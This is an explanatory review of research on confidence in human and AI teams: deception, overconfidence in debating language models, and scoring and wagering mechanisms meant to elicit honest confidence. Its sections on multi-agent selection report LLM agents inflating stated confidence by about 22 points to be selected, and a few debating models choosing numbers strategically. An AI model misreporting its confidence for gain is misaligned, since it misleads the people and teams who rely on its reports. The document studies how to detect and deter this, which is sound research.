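Lying worked well but was rare. Pulford and colleagues argue that players deceived their partners mainly by withholding the answer at the start, which makes a player seem less confident and so less worth following. If that is right, the better-informed players tried to mislead their partners in about a third of trials.

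The evidence for this reading is weak. Partners were right almost as often when the better-informed player let them answer first and then told the truth (78%) as when that player told the truth immediately (80%), and waiting earned the better-informed player almost nothing extra. The better-informed players also had innocent reasons to wait. In the 2018 experiment with text and speech, where nobody could gain by misleading a partner, the better-informed student let the other answer first in 27% of trials, compared with 31% here. Most of the successful deception therefore probably came from outright lies.

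The less-informed players' last spoken answers were right in 76.62% of trials, and their written answers in 74.07%. This gap of about 2.5 percentage points is one measure of the accuracy they lost, although the paper attributes it to deception in one place and to distrust of correct advice in another. The gap doesn't include players who had already been misled by their partner or had stopped listening by the end of the conversation.

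The figures for all the trials suggest that distrust did much more harm than lying. In 24% of trials, the better-informed player was right and the partner was wrong. Successful lies account for about 5 of these 24 percentage points. In the other 19, the better-informed player had given the right answer, but the partner wrote down the wrong one. If the less-informed players had always copied their partner's last spoken answer, they would have been right 91% of the time. The players didn't know which of them had the better information, but neither did the students in the 2018 experiments, who agreed on the right shape in about 85% of trials.

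A conflict of interest can therefore damage a team even when most of its members are honest. Listeners who know that a speaker might gain by misleading them have reason to discount confident statements, and they lose useful information when those statements are true.

### Believing one's own exaggeration

Trying to persuade others can also change what speakers believe about themselves, so even an honest private report may be exaggerated. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, gave 600 Americans a general-knowledge test online. Half then wrote an essay to convince readers that they had done well, and afterward estimated their own scores. The others made the estimate before they knew about the essay. Both groups could earn money for an accurate estimate, so the essay writers had no reason to keep exaggerating on purpose.

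The two groups had almost identical scores, about 24 out of 31. Writing the essay had small effects on confidence. Relative to their actual scores, the essay writers' estimates were 0.82 questions higher than the other group's. The essay writers also thought they had beaten 73% of the other participants, compared with 70% in the other group. Participants slightly underestimated their scores on average, so the essay made them less underconfident about the number of right answers. But both groups considerably overestimated how they compared with other people, and the essay increased this overestimate.

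The way people sought feedback may explain this. Some participants could choose ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Those about to write the essay had answered 80% of their chosen questions correctly, compared with 67% for those about to estimate their scores. Someone who mostly checks the answers they are sure of will overestimate how well they did. However, the researchers found no clear evidence that the effect on beliefs was larger when people could choose their feedback.

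A laboratory version with 100 Australian students gave a larger difference of 2.82 questions. About 1.1 questions of that difference arose because the essay writers happened to do worse on the test, and the difference in the estimates themselves wasn't statistically significant. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele had earlier found that people who expected to persuade an interviewer of their ability also became more overconfident, so more than one study design supports the direction of the effect.

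Asking members to be honest may not be enough for a team that weights answers by confidence, because a member who has spent an hour arguing for a diagnosis may sincerely report too much confidence in it. Collecting the ratings before the discussion avoids at least this source of error, though members who know they will have to defend their answers may already be biased.

### Language models that receive confident statements

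Confident wording also affects language models, even when it carries no information. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested this on models that reason in text before deciding whether to answer a question themselves or call a tool for help. They stopped each model near the end of its reasoning, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and let it continue. The preceding text was the same in both versions, so any difference in the model's decision came from the inserted sentence.

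Nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) each answered two sets of questions. In all 18 combinations of model and question set, the model called the tool more often after the expression of doubt, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points. Some models hardly reacted, and for one the difference was only 1.3 points on one set of questions.

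When a model reads the expression of doubt, it should call the tool if it can't answer the question alone and ignore the doubt if it can. Saxena and Upadhyay had the models answer the same questions without a tool, then checked whether the changes in their decisions matched what they could do. A median of 42% of the changes were in the right direction, a median of 2 points more than if the same number of changes had fallen on questions at random. Yet without any inserted sentence, the models usually called the tool more often on questions they couldn't answer alone, so they had some relevant information about their own ability.

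The experiment is only indirect evidence about how one model reacts to another, because the inserted sentence was part of the model's own reasoning. In a control test, the researchers attributed the confidence or doubt to an expert instead. The first-person version had at least as large an effect as the expert version in 16 of the 18 combinations, so a model may respond less to confidence that comes from someone else. The experiment also measured whether the model decided to seek help, not which of two conflicting answers it chose.

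### Language models that argue a case

Language models can also become more confident while arguing, with no new evidence that they are right. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates on policy questions between pairs drawn from ten models, all now superseded. After each speech, the models privately stated their chance of winning, from 0 to 100.

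Since only one side can win a debate, the two sides' estimated chances of winning should add up to 100% and average 50%. The models' estimates averaged 72.9% before they saw their opponent's arguments and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident. The researchers couldn't reliably establish who had won because the AI judges often disagreed, but the average confidence was too high regardless of who won.

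Some of the initial confidence could have come from a model's belief that it was stronger than its opponent. To rule this out, Prasad and Nguyen had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. In other versions, they told the models that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, or let both sides see each other's stated confidence.

| Debate | Confidence after first speech | Confidence after last speech | Rise in points |
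| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 10.3 |
| Against a copy, private numbers | 64.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 |
| Against a copy, told the chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 |
| Against a copy, public numbers | 63.5% | 74.2% | 10.7 |

The models' public confidence numbers were no higher than their private ones and rose by about the same amount, which suggests that the models weren't inflating their confidence to intimidate their opponents. Hertz's human advisers, by contrast, exaggerated more or less depending on how the client was treating them.

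Prasad and Nguyen see signs of strategy in the public debates. When a model's private reasoning included a numerical estimate, that estimate differed from the stated number 20.4% of the time in public debates and 17.6% of the time in private ones. The difference is small, and in both settings some of the stated numbers were lower than the private estimates. A few models wrote that they were choosing a number for strategic reasons, so bluffing may have occurred in individual cases without explaining the average confidence.

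People also overestimate their chances in debates. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of American college debaters who put their chance of winning at 65% on average, close to the models' figure when debating copies of themselves. The students' estimates varied more, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with about 15 for the models.

Confidence may have risen because each model spent the debate building the case for its own side. When the prompt also asked the models to consider why their opponent could win, their confidence rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. The added instruction made the models less one-sided, but each opponent still gave itself about a 70% chance of winning, though only one could win.

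## Scoring rules and wagers that reward honest confidence

A team can discourage overconfidence by rewarding members, in money or points, according to how well their stated confidence matches the results. A formula that adds a member's stated confidence for right answers and subtracts it for wrong ones encourages exaggeration. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because members expect to score best by reporting what they really believe.

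### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A widely used proper scoring rule is the Brier score. If r is the reported confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is 1 − (r − y)². Suppose a member is 60% sure of an answer:

| Reported confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% (honest) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
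| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

In general, a member with true belief q who reports r expects a score of 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)². Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when r = q, and misreporting by d in either direction lowers the expected score by d². The term q(1 − q) shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1, so members who know more expect higher scores.

Some researchers leave out the "1 −", so a lower score is better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models, does this. On that scale, a model that guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The test counts a refusal as a guess at 25%, because leaving refusals out would improve the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions.

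Another proper rule scores a member by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It punishes confident mistakes much more severely, and a wrong answer at 100% scores minus infinity. *REHEARSE* (2025), which has language models play a scoring game of this kind, therefore caps their confidence below 100%.

### When confidence also wins selection

Team members may want more than a good score. An AI agent may gain work, computing power or influence when a team uses its answer, and the team may decide whether to use it based on the agent's stated confidence. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Brier score can't generally prevent agents from inflating their confidence in this situation.

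Suppose an agent would be selected only if it overstated its confidence by d. By overstating, it gains the benefit of selection, b, and loses ηd², where η is the weight on the score. The agent therefore benefits on net whenever b > ηd². If η = 1 and b = 0.04, it benefits from any overstatement below 0.2 (20 percentage points) that gets it selected.

A larger η narrows this range but can't eliminate it, because the agent gets the whole benefit as soon as it crosses the cutoff, while a small overstatement incurs almost no penalty. To deter an agent one percentage point short of the cutoff, the platform would have to raise η from 1 to 400.

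Zhou and colleagues studied groups of six agents. Four ran on small open-weight models (two on Qwen3-4B and two on Qwen3-8B), and two ran on the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one task, the agents searched the web for documents relevant to 200 queries, and the platform used the documents from the two most confident agents. In the other, they diagnosed 50 database faults. Each agent investigated a different possible cause and compared findings with the others over two rounds. The platform then passed on the two diagnoses stated with the most confidence.

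The researchers used the search task to see how agents respond to the incentive unaided. They fixed each agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence, then asked it to report its confidence again under one of three payoff conditions. The last column below covers only agents whose initial confidence was too low for them to be selected.

| Reward described to the agent | Change in confidence from neutral | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
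| --- | --- | --- |
| None (neutral) | – | 0% |
| Benefit from selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit from selection plus Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The agents inflated their confidence by about 22 percentage points when only selection counted, much as the human advisers competing for a client had exaggerated theirs. Adding the Brier score removed about two thirds of that increase, but half of the agents still crossed the cutoff.

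The Brier score worked better than its incentives can explain. The benefit of being selected and the weight on the score were both 1, so an agent would have gained from almost any overstatement that got it selected. An agent that calculated its best report would have ignored the score and reported confidence above the cutoff. The agents may have become more careful because the instructions mentioned accuracy.

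### Compensated scoring and audited pivot scoring

If the benefit of selection is the problem, the platform can take it away again. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, worked out such payments for experts who care about the decision that their forecast will influence. In the version tested by Zhou and colleagues, called compensated proper scoring, the platform pays each agent

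−G + (z/ε)ηS.

G is the agent's benefit from selection, S is its Brier score, and z is 1 if the platform checks the agent's answer and 0 if it doesn't. Adding the benefit itself cancels −G and leaves only the score, so honesty is again the agent's best strategy.

The factor z/ε lets the platform check only some answers without changing the expected payment. The platform audits each answer with probability ε, whatever confidence the agent reported, and z is 1 if the answer is audited and 0 if it isn't. If the platform audits 30% of answers, it multiplies the score by about 3.33 for an audited answer and by zero for an unaudited one.

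The researchers' own proposal, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism (APSM), adds two terms:

−G + (z/ε)(xy + ηS) − P.

- The credit xy rewards a selected agent for being right. Here x is the value of its place (zero if it misses selection) and y is 1 if its answer is right.
- The pivot charge P is the loss that the agent's presence causes the others, measured by their own reports. If the agent takes the only place from a rival who reports 70%, and the place is worth 1, the charge is 0.70.

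Together, these terms penalize an agent for displacing a better candidate. Suppose an agent is 60% sure and its rival for the only place reports 70%. The benefit of selection is 0.04 and η is 1. The agent would lose the place if it reported honestly, but could win it by claiming 75%.

| Payment rule | Expected total if honest | Expected total if claiming 75% | Effect of overstating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
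| Selection benefit plus Brier score | 0.7600 | 0.7775 | +0.0175 |
| Compensated scoring | 0.7600 | 0.7375 | −0.0225 |
| APSM | 0.7600 | 0.6375 | −0.1225 |

Under APSM, the agent expects a credit of 0.60 for taking the place but is charged 0.70. It therefore expects to lose 0.10, in addition to the 0.0225 it loses on the Brier score.

The Brier score is still necessary because, without it, every report that leads to the same selection earns the same amount. In one case, an agent with a true belief of 16.5% could report anything from 1% to 36% without changing its expected payment.

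### How well the repairs worked

When Zhou and colleagues tested the repairs on the search task, each agent had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of every report it was allowed to make. The tool didn't mark the best one, and the agent chose which report to make.

| Payment rule, with payoff tool | Average distance from initial confidence | Crossed the cutoff | Same selection as with honest reports |
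| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection benefit plus Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| APSM | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The tool used the agent's initial confidence as the true probability, so under either repair the honest report had the highest payoff in the list. The experiment therefore shows that models can usually pick the largest number from a list. It didn't test whether they would report honestly after only reading a description of the payoffs, because the unaided test didn't include either repair. With the plain Brier score, agents with the tool crossed the cutoff more often than unaided agents (75.3% against 51.6%), presumably because they could see that crossing it raised their payoff.

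Compensated scoring is simpler, and the agents followed it more accurately. APSM's advantage is that agents lose more by making a report that changes the selection. On average, such a report lowered an agent's payoff by at least 0.65 under APSM and 0.34 under compensated scoring. This difference matters when agents misjudge their payoffs. In one set of simulations, a program chose the reports using payoff estimates to which the researchers had added random errors. The selection changed in 11.2% of cases under APSM and 18.6% under compensated scoring. With exact calculations, the two repairs did equally well.

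In the database task, where a program again chose the reports, APSM raised the success rate of the two selected diagnoses from 62.7% under a plain Brier score to 90.7%. Compensated scoring led to the same selections as APSM.

Auditing fewer answers saves work but makes payments more variable. When the platform audited 10% of answers instead of all of them, the variance of payments was 15 times as high on the search task and 30 times as high on the database task. In more than half of the rounds, it audited nobody. The added variance might bother an agent that dislikes risk, but not one that cares only about its average payment.

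Both guarantees also fail if the agent has a benefit that the platform doesn't know about, such as future business for the company that runs it. Suppose this hidden benefit is worth 0.05. Under compensated scoring, an agent gains by overstating its confidence by up to 22 percentage points if doing so wins it selection. Under APSM, with one place worth 1, an agent gains by overtaking a rival less than about 5 points ahead. In the researchers' simulations, getting the benefit wrong by 5% reduced the share of queries with the honest selection from 100% to 46.5% under APSM and to about 15% under compensated scoring. Neither repair deals with agents that collude.

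Honest reports are also only as useful as the beliefs behind them. When Zhou and colleagues had the agents improve their confidence together before reporting, the average squared error of their probabilities fell from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the selected documents also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probabilities were more accurate on average but worse at showing which agent had the better documents. APSM preserved the agents' ranking by confidence exactly, so it could not improve that ranking.

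### Stakes as weights

Scoring rules also need someone to fund the rewards. In a wagering mechanism, the members pay one another. Each submits a forecast and stakes an amount on it, and the team can use the stakes as weights when it averages the forecasts. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, analyze a version based on the Brier score. A member who stakes w and scores s gains or loses

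w(s − m),

where m is the average score of all the members, weighted by their stakes.

Suppose two doctors each stake $10 on whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The first says 80% and the second says 50%. If there is a fracture, they score 0.96 and 0.75. The average is 0.855, so the first doctor wins $1.05 from the second. If there is no fracture, the first doctor loses $1.95. If the 80% is accurate, the first doctor gains 45 cents on average.

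The gains and losses always cancel, and nobody can lose more than their stake. Members gain nothing by splitting a stake among several false identities, which is useful when the members are AI agents, because they are easy to copy. Members do best by forecasting honestly if they don't change their beliefs when they see the others' bets. If they do change them, a small bias can arise, which shrinks as each member's share of the total stakes gets smaller.

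But these stakes make poor weights, because the team can't use them to tell a slight advantage from a large one. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) point out in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* that a member who expects to beat the others should stake as much as the rules allow, and one who expects to do worse should stake nothing.

### The WALLA payout

Luo and colleagues propose a family of mechanisms called WALLA, in which a member receives

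w(s − b − c₃w).

Here b is a comparison score that depends only on the other members' forecasts and stakes, and c₃ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Since a member can't influence b, an honest forecast is best for any stake above zero, even if the member has learned from the others' forecasts.

The last term makes large stakes increasingly expensive. Let A be the member's expected advantage, meaning the expected value of s − b. The expected payout is then Aw − c₃w². Its slope, A − 2c₃w, is zero when

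w = A/(2c₃).

This is the best wager if A is positive. If A is zero or negative, any stake loses money on average, so the best wager is zero. With c₃ = 0.5, the value Luo and colleagues used, the best stake equals the expected advantage. A member with an expected advantage of 0.10 earns 0.005 on average by staking 0.10. Staking more to gain influence reduces those average earnings, which fall to zero at a stake of 0.20 and become a loss above that.

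As with Zhou's mechanisms, the price works only if members have no outside reason to want influence. If each unit staked also brings a hidden benefit v, the best stake rises to (A + v)/(2c₃). A member with an advantage of 0.10 and a hidden benefit of 0.05 would stake 0.15, which is 50% more than it should.

A sincerely overconfident member will also stake too much. In the earlier team, A, B and C are right 70%, 75% and 75% of the time. If A believes it is right 95% of the time, it expects a score of 0.95 against 0.81 for the others, so it stakes 0.14. Its actual average score is 0.73, below the others' 0.81, so it loses money. This loss gives A a reason to correct itself, which the log-odds formula does not.

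However, even a calibrated A should stake nothing, because it expects to score 0.79 and the others do better. Losing A's vote makes the team less accurate, since a majority vote of all three is right 82.5% of the time and B alone only 75%. WALLA rewards members for scoring better than the others, but a weaker member with independent information can also make the team more accurate.

The designer can define b in two ways. WALLA I uses the average of the other members' scores, which lets a member profit from their disagreement. If two others with equal stakes say 20% and 80%, their scores average 0.66 whatever the outcome, while a member who says 50% always scores 0.75. A small stake on 50% therefore wins every time, even if the member knows nothing about the question. WALLA II prevents this by scoring the average of the others' forecasts, which here is 50% and also scores 0.75. But under WALLA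 II, a member can sometimes expect to gain when another member's forecast improves.

Neither version always balances its budget. With the researchers' settings, the operator could have to cover a shortfall of up to 0.5 points per question, however many members take part. A higher c₃ lowers this limit but also makes everyone stake less.

### WALLA against centrally learned weights

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA on four older language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialized in medicine. They left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each one to set the model's stakes based on its internal state. The networks learned from past payouts.

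The main comparison was with stacked generalization, in which a central system uses the internal states of all the models to learn how to weight them. A company could do this with its own models, but independent providers might not grant such access. The table also shows equal weights and weights based on each model's own confidence. In the first test, four copies of one model answered questions about medical research, and only one copy, chosen at random, received the relevant abstract. The other tests used four different models, and in the last test one of them received the abstract.

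| Questions | Equal weights | Confidence weights | WALLA I | Central weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical research, four copies | 71.7% | 79.2% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Medical exams | 76.5% | 74.4% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Academic knowledge | 85.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| School science | 87.4% | 89.2% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| Medical research, different models | 76.5% | 77.3% | 82.1% | 84.8% |

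In every test, WALLA came within 3 percentage points of the central weights and beat confidence weights by 0.2 to almost 8 points. It didn't always beat the best single model, which scored 79.8% on the medical exams, 87.2% on academic knowledge and 90.4% on school science.

Its advantage was largest on a set of artificial forecasting questions, where extra evidence often showed that the outcome was more uncertain than it had seemed. The one informed copy out of four was therefore less confident than the others, and confidence weights always gave it the least influence. The resulting forecasts were 44 percentage points from the correct probabilities on average, compared with 33 for equal weights, 9 for WALLA and 6 for the central weights. With twelve copies, the central weights' error rose only to 8 points, but WALLA's rose to 24, probably because the small stakes of the eleven uninformed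 copies added up.

Correcting the models' probabilities beforehand also helped, raising WALLA's accuracy from 82.1% to 86.2% on the last test in the table and from 81.2% to 82.5% on the medical exams. It slightly lowered accuracy on school science. The correction depended on the model's internal state for each question, so it could improve discrimination as well as calibration.

These experiments didn't test whether WALLA resists cheating, because the forecasts came straight from the models' token probabilities and training moved the stake networks toward the best wager. The argument that members have no reason to exaggerate depends on the proof, which assumes that they care only about their average payout.

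### A pilot with fictional money

A prompt can also create stakes. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three language models predicted whether six other models would correctly answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions. In the control version, they only predicted "correct" or "incorrect". In the betting version, they started with 1,000,000 units of a made-up currency, LLMCoin, and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, winning that amount if they were right and losing it if they were wrong.

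Betting hardly changed accuracy, which was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). But the size of a stake was informative:

| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Predictions that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

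Part of this pattern may come from timing, because the models could bet more as their balances grew, and their predictions also improved over the four rounds, from 75% right to 87%. The models in the control version weren't asked for their confidence, so the pilot can't show that stakes are more informative than stated probabilities.

The payout was also not a proper scoring rule. To maximize its expected balance, a model should have bet 100,000 on the predictions it was most confident in and the minimum on the rest until it had enough money for more large bets. The models mostly spread their money instead. They might have been avoiding risk, or they might have been using the stake as another way to state their confidence.

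### Do rewards in a prompt motivate a model?

A scoring rule can make members honest only if points motivate them. A language model that reads about a payment receives nothing it can spend, and offers of money seem to have little effect on how well it answers. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) promised five models, all now old, a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars for a correct answer, or threatened them with various consequences for a wrong one. Neither the tips nor the threats had a meaningful overall effect on accuracy on difficult science and engineering questions. This is weak evidence about honesty, though, because money might motivate a model that is still unable to answer any better.

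Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used a more direct test that required no extra knowledge. Models gained 1 point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one, and scored 0 for declining to answer. Answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

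The models almost never declined to answer, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano was only 51% confident on average, but with penalties of 10 or more, its decisions to answer or decline matched its confidence just 19% of the time. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

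Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was too low. This improved the average score of all ten models on the very hard questions, but every score was still below the zero a model would have got by declining every question. Even the correct threshold couldn't fully protect the models because they were too overconfident.

This seems to conflict with Zhou's experiment, in which describing a reward raised confidence by 22 percentage points. One difference is that Zhou's agents could win selection by writing a higher number, so the description of the reward also hinted at which way to move. A model could follow that hint without trying to earn the reward. If the agents had been maximizing their payoffs, the Brier score would not have restrained them at all. The evidence therefore shows that a reward in a prompt can change what a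 model reports, but not that the model is pursuing the reward.

The inflated number harms a team equally whether or not the model reported it to win. But the reason for the inflation affects the remedy, because a scoring rule in a prompt can't be relied on to produce the honesty that the mathematics predicts. The score can be used in training instead. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains a model to minimize a version of the Brier score, which pushes it toward accurate confidence, and researchers have also trained models to state calibrated confidence in debates. A scoring game like the one in *REHEARSE* might also help, even if the prospect of points doesn't affect behavior, because the model's past scores contain information about where it was overconfident.

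## Combining human and AI answers by formula

A team that keeps a record of its past answers can combine human and AI answers without relying on either member to report confidence honestly. The human and the AI answer separately, and the team fits a formula to the record to learn how well each member's confidence predicts accuracy. The formula can then scale down the confidence of a member who always sounds too sure, whether or not the member meant to exaggerate.

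### One learned weight per member

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, do this with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of one of two outcomes. Each member contributes one number, x. Its size is the member's confidence, and its sign shows the member's choice, positive for the first option and negative for the second. With x₁ for the human and x₂ for the AI, the probability that the first option is right is

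p = 1/(1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂))).

The weights b₁ and b₂ come from past questions with known answers, and b₀ allows for one option being right more often than the other. Each additional team member adds one term to the formula.

Suppose the human picks the first option with a confidence of 80 on a 100-point scale, and the human's weight is 0.02. This adds 1.6 to the total. The AI picks the second option with a confidence of 0.5 on its own scale, and its weight is 2. This subtracts 1.0. The total is 0.6, which corresponds to a 65% chance that the first option is right.

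The members can use different scales because the weights convert them to a common one. If both reported calibrated log-odds and made independent errors, each weight would be 1 and the formula would reduce to the optimal vote of Nitzan and Paroush. An overconfident member would get a weight below 1. The weights also shrink when members tend to make the same mistakes, so shared evidence counts for less.

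However, a formula with one weight per member can't capture every pattern. If it were fitted to the 70 X-rays that illustrated the no-free-lunch theorem, it would give each of the ten disputed X-rays about a 60% chance of showing a fracture, although none does. Adding a term that multiplies the two members' numbers would fix this, but Yáñez and colleagues tried such terms on real data and found no improvement.

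### Noisy images and neuroscience results

The first test used ImageNet-16H, a set of pictures distorted to make them harder to classify, which Nalisnick and colleagues also used. People had rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Yáñez and colleagues combined the people's answers with those of five older image classifiers. On the most distorted pictures, most of the classifiers were more accurate than the people. Even so, adding a human improved every team of one or two classifiers.

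This gain did not depend on confidence. When the researchers set every confidence to 1, leaving only the choices and the learned weights, teams with a human did as well as before, and pairs of classifiers did better. The classifiers had given high probabilities to most of their answers, right or wrong, so their confidence carried little information. With 16 categories, a formula can also learn from the choices themselves, for example that one member is better at recognizing boats.

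The second test used BrainBench, in which participants pick the real abstract from two versions of a neuroscience abstract. In the other version, GPT-4 has changed the results, for example from "decreases" to "increases". Neuroscientists gave 503 answers to 100 of these questions and rated their confidence with a slider. The AI members were three sizes of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Each model's answer was the version with the lower perplexity, and its confidence was the difference in perplexity between the two versions.

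The neuroscientists were right about 70% of the time, and their confidence was informative:

| Neuroscientists' confidence | Answers | Right | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 174 | 63.2% | 0.54 |
| Moderate | 185 | 66.5% | 0.69 |
| High | 144 | 81.9% | 1.51 |

A highly confident answer should therefore get almost three times the weight of an unsure one. The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, and their confidence also rose with their accuracy. Adding a human improved all seven possible teams of models. A model gained more from a human partner than from another model, so the benefit didn't come just from having an extra member.

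This time the gain depended on confidence. When Yáñez and colleagues removed it, the teams became less accurate overall, and those with a human were no longer reliably better than those without. They also tried a version of the formula that can flatten a member's confidence ratings toward a constant, which should help when a member is accurate but its confidence is random. This made no difference on BrainBench, where no member's confidence was random. They conclude that using confidence was at least as good as ignoring it in both tasks, but the pairs of image classifiers are an exception.

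The BrainBench conditions favored the human. The researchers avoided the strongest models and used the set of questions on which the models' lead was smaller, because a far superior member leaves little for a partner to add. Today's models are much stronger than Llama 2, so the same neuroscientists would probably add less to them.

### Why a weaker human can help

A member who is less accurate overall can still be the better choice on some questions. Suppose an AI system is right 75% of the time. It reports 90% confidence on half of the questions and 60% on the other half, and its accuracy matches its confidence on each half. A human is right 70% of the time on both halves. A team that uses the AI's answer when the AI reports 90% confidence and the human's answer otherwise is right on 80% of the questions.

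Without stated confidence, each member of this team would have a fixed weight across all two-option questions, and the member with the larger weight would decide every disagreement. The team could then do no better than always following the AI, which is correct 75% of the time.

The gain also requires that the human be more accurate than the AI on the questions where the AI is unsure. Suppose the human finds the same questions hard, and is right on 85% of the half where the AI is confident and 55% of the other half. The human's overall accuracy is still 70%, but the AI is now more accurate on both halves, so the team's accuracy falls back to 75%.

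BrainBench partly met this condition. Questions that were hard for one Llama model were usually hard for the others, but they overlapped less with the questions that were hard for the neuroscientists.

### The earlier Bayesian model

The regression simplifies a method from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022) by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, who created the ImageNet-16H data. Their model assumes that each member has a hidden score for every category. The score is higher on average for the correct category, and two members' scores for the same category are correlated. A classifier's scores determine the probabilities it reports. A person's scores determine which category they name and whether they rate their confidence low, medium or high. Fitting the model to pictures with known answers let the researchers estimate the correlation and then find the most probable category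 for each new picture.

The correlation was about 0.4 between a human and a classifier, compared with about 0.7 between two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. In the paper's formulas, a member's signal strength is the average gap between its scores for correct and incorrect categories, divided by the scores' random spread. If two members are equally strong and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the pair's signal strength is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times that of one member. A partner therefore adds 8% at a correlation of 0.7, 20% at 0.4, and 41% at zero. The 41% gain is the same as for the equally sensitive pairs of Bahrami and colleagues.

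If the human's strength is only a fraction k of the classifier's, the factor becomes

√((1 + k² − 2kρ)/(1 − ρ²)).

With a correlation of 0.4, a human with 80% of the classifier's strength adds 9%, and one with 60% adds only 2%. At 40%, where the ratio of strengths, k, equals the correlation, the human adds nothing. Since a second, equally strong classifier would add 8%, a human needs nearly 80% of the classifier's strength to be the better partner. Likewise, pairing a human with AlexNet, a weak image classifier from 2012, didn't always beat pairing two humans.

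On BrainBench, the regression was more accurate than the older Bayesian model and orders of magnitude faster, running in seconds. Yáñez and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian model lost information by sorting confidence into a few levels. But the two methods did about equally well for human-machine teams on the less distorted pictures.

### When the less accurate AI makes the better team

In Li and Steyvers's inversion scenario, an AI's better discrimination outweighs its lower accuracy. This can also happen when the AI's confidence varies continuously.

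They assume that the log-odds of the AI's confidence follow one normal curve for right answers and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. The curves are d standard deviations apart, so the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. The AI's accuracy is θ. In the simplest version, the person is perfectly calibrated and has the same confidence, c, on every question, so c is also the person's accuracy.

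The best rule uses the AI's answer whenever its confidence is above a switch point, the level at which the AI is right exactly as often as the person. The team's accuracy is then

c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)],

where r is the person's log-odds minus the AI's, ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ)), divided by d, minus d/2. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do.

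Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and can work with either of two AI systems:

| | First AI | Second AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy alone | 65% | 75% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Distance between the curves, d | 1.81 | 0.36 |
| Right answers below the switch point | 22% | 19% |
| Wrong answers below the switch point | 85% | 30% |
| Questions left to the person | 44% | 22% |
| Team's accuracy | 81.6% | 76.0% |

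The first AI is 10 percentage points less accurate than the second, but its team with the person is almost 6 points more accurate. Its confidence is below the switch point on 85% of its errors, so those questions go to the person. The second AI's confidence is above the switch point on 70% of its errors, so the team keeps those wrong answers.

These figures depend on the person being perfectly calibrated and still being right 70% of the time when the AI is unsure. If the person were right on only half of the questions left to them, the team with the first AI would score 72.8%, less than the second AI alone.

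Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested the theory on 4,000 pairings of people and classifiers from the ImageNet-16H data. For each picture, the rule chose the member with the higher success rate at its stated confidence. The teams' predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.92, but the AI's discrimination had only about half the predicted effect. Li and Steyvers met the calibration assumption by replacing people's confidence ratings with their actual success rates, calculated from the same pictures. A real team would have to estimate these rates from earlier cases.

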